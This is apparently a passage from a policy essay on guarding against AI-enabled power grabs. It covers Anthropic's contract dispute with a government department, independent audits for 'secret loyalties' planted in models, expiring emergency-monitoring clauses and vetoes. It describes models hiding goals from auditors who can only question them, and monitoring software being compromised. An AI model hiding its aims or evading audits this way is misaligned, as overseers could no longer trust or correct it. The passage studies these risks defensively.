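
Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on government power. Its limits were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Having several suppliers guarded against dependence on one company, but it also weakened Anthropic's ability to act as a check, because the department could more easily reject a supplier that objected. The refusal did make the disagreement public, which gave courts, journalists and legislators a chance to respond. But nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might set limits that served its own interests.

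The case also shows how hard it can be for a law-following agent to determine what the law is. An agent told in February to cancel the department's contracts with Anthropic would have waited six months for Judge Lin's decision, and a different court then approved the designation under a different statute. The appeals court's reasoning could discourage companies from building such agents, because the department might call a company a supply chain risk if its model refused an order that the company considered unlawful and the department considered lawful. The reported rulings don't address that situation, and a statute requiring government AI to follow the law could prevent it.

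### Testing for secret loyalties

Anthropic stated its limits openly, but a model with a secret loyalty would appear to accept every order. In the United States, the bodies best placed to look for such loyalties all belong to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that these bodies have good reason to find a loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but no incentive to find one that favours the executive itself.

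The executive also has a lot of influence over the companies. It awards them contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. A company could guess what an official would like and bias its model without being asked. An evaluator with enough access to check a model may also be able to influence how the company changes it.

The Foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, either within the Government Accountability Office or as a new body. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and report to Congress, and where possible to the public. Independent researchers could start now by testing the commercial models that congressional offices already use. Companies might welcome this testing, because if an official asked for a hidden bias, they could reply that the auditors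 would find it.

Whether auditors would find a hidden goal depends on their access. In an experiment the Foundation describes, researchers planted one in a model. Auditors found it when they could examine the model's weights and training data, but a team that could only question the model failed. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a later test in which auditors without inside access missed narrow loyalties, even though they knew roughly what to look for. An outside evaluator without legal rights of access might therefore offer little more than false reassurance.

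Banerjee (2026) is more optimistic in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* He argues that defenders have stronger tools against AI than against human sleeper agents, who can plan silently, keep private notes and meet accomplices unobserved. However, he finds it plausible that models could become better at hiding their aims than researchers are at finding them.

Banerjee's view fits the Foundation's better than it first appears, and the Foundation's proposal draws on his report, *AI Integrity*. Defenders have an advantage only if they can look inside the model and want to find the loyalty. If only the executive has that access, the advantage doesn't protect the public from a model loyal to the executive. The experiments also used loyalties that researchers had planted, so they can't show how well auditors would find a loyalty that a government or company had spent years hiding.

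Congress's evaluator could also be captured, for example if the president's party controlled both chambers. Two evaluators answering to different institutions would be harder to capture, especially if they used different tools, since, as *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns, someone could compromise the monitoring software itself. Both evaluators would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one they tested, because a company could install an altered version afterward.

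### Commitments that expire

The safeguards described so far try to prevent misuse, while temporary commitments limit how long it can last by making a power end unless people renew it. These commitments matter most where AI enforces the rules, because an AI-enforced constitution with no right of amendment could bind people long after they had all changed their minds.

An institutional veto, a related protection, lets a particular body stop an action. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose vetoes over the transfer of AI research to military uses, with triggers set in advance, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. They cite nuclear inspections and medical ethics committees as precedents. Their numerical model is less persuasive because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable. With six actors in a chain of responsibility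 and default settings, about 13 percent of the responsibility is enforceable without a veto and 100 percent with one. They also acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto.

The following invented clause combines these ideas. Suppose that a country uses AI to monitor a million orders for synthetic DNA a day after an engineered outbreak, under an agreement with these terms:

1. Monitoring ends after 180 days.
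2. Parliament and an independent audit board can renew it for another 180 days, but only if both vote to do so in the final month.
3. A tied vote or a missed vote counts as a refusal.
4. Either body can end the monitoring early.
5. The AI must accept the result and may not try to influence the vote.

Both parliament and the audit board must agree to renew the system, so the board can still refuse if the government controls parliament. Suppose the government has a 20 percent chance of controlling each body. If those chances are independent, it controls both 4 percent of the time. If winning one election gives it both, the figure is 20 percent and the second body adds no protection. Letting courts and opposition parties appoint the board, for terms that don't follow elections, would keep the two bodies more independent. But the monitored laboratories could also gain control of a body, and they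 would need only one to block renewal. If they had an independent 20 percent chance of controlling each, they could shut down a useful system 36 percent of the time.

**A prolonged crisis.** Three years of monitoring would require six renewals and 12 favourable votes. If each vote had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly going against renewal, the system would have only a 54 percent chance of surviving all six. The two bodies could restart it, but even a week's gap might be dangerous. They might also start renewing out of habit, since legislators can meet a deadline to vote without reconsidering the powers. This habit would be less dangerous if, at each renewal, they had to list the powers they still needed and all the others ended.

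**The country may become unable to do without the tool.** After two years, it may have only enough trained staff to check 2,000 orders a day. Both bodies could still vote against renewal, but that would leave the other 998,000 orders unchecked, so they would have little real choice. The Anthropic dispute is a small real example. Anthropic pointed out in its court filings that the department wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use the company. That is about as long as the clause's whole first term, so the country would have to start preparing a replacement on the first day.

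The clause protects reasonably well against a captured parliament, but it needs an addition to protect against dependence on the system. Every two months, the country could switch the system off for a day, have staff screen the riskiest orders with a second supplier's software, and give both bodies the results before they vote. This would cost money and let some dangerous orders through. But if the country can't cope with one planned day without the system, the system's expiry date offers little protection.

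### Evidence for each safeguard

The ratings below concern how well each safeguard would hold up against a determined government or company. No safeguard has been tested against AI as capable as the coup argument assumes.

| Safeguard | Threat covered | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-favoured design | Plotters and cartels using coordination tools | Very weak: an argument whose proponents don't yet know which designs qualify |
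| Equal access | One branch of government having much better AI than the others | Weak: Congress has commercial models, but access alone doesn't show that it can restrain the executive |
| Several suppliers | Dependence on one company, and one model's errors | Moderate for dependence; weak for errors, because different models may fail together |
| Law-following AI | Leaders who give unlawful orders | Weak: tests of legal knowledge don't show that AI will keep refusing under pressure |
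| Limits set by AI companies | Uses that a company considers dangerous, even if they are lawful | Weak: in the main public case, the government turned against the company and could use other suppliers |
| Independent loyalty audits | Models that secretly serve a company, a state or an official | Moderate with full access to the model, weak without it |
| Expiry dates with two renewals | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Weak for AI: governments have given up emergency powers, but not ones that depended on an irreplaceable AI system |
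| Vetoes and amendment rights | Harmful uses, and AI-enforced rules that people can no longer change | Weak: precedents from other fields, and a model that assumes vetoes work |
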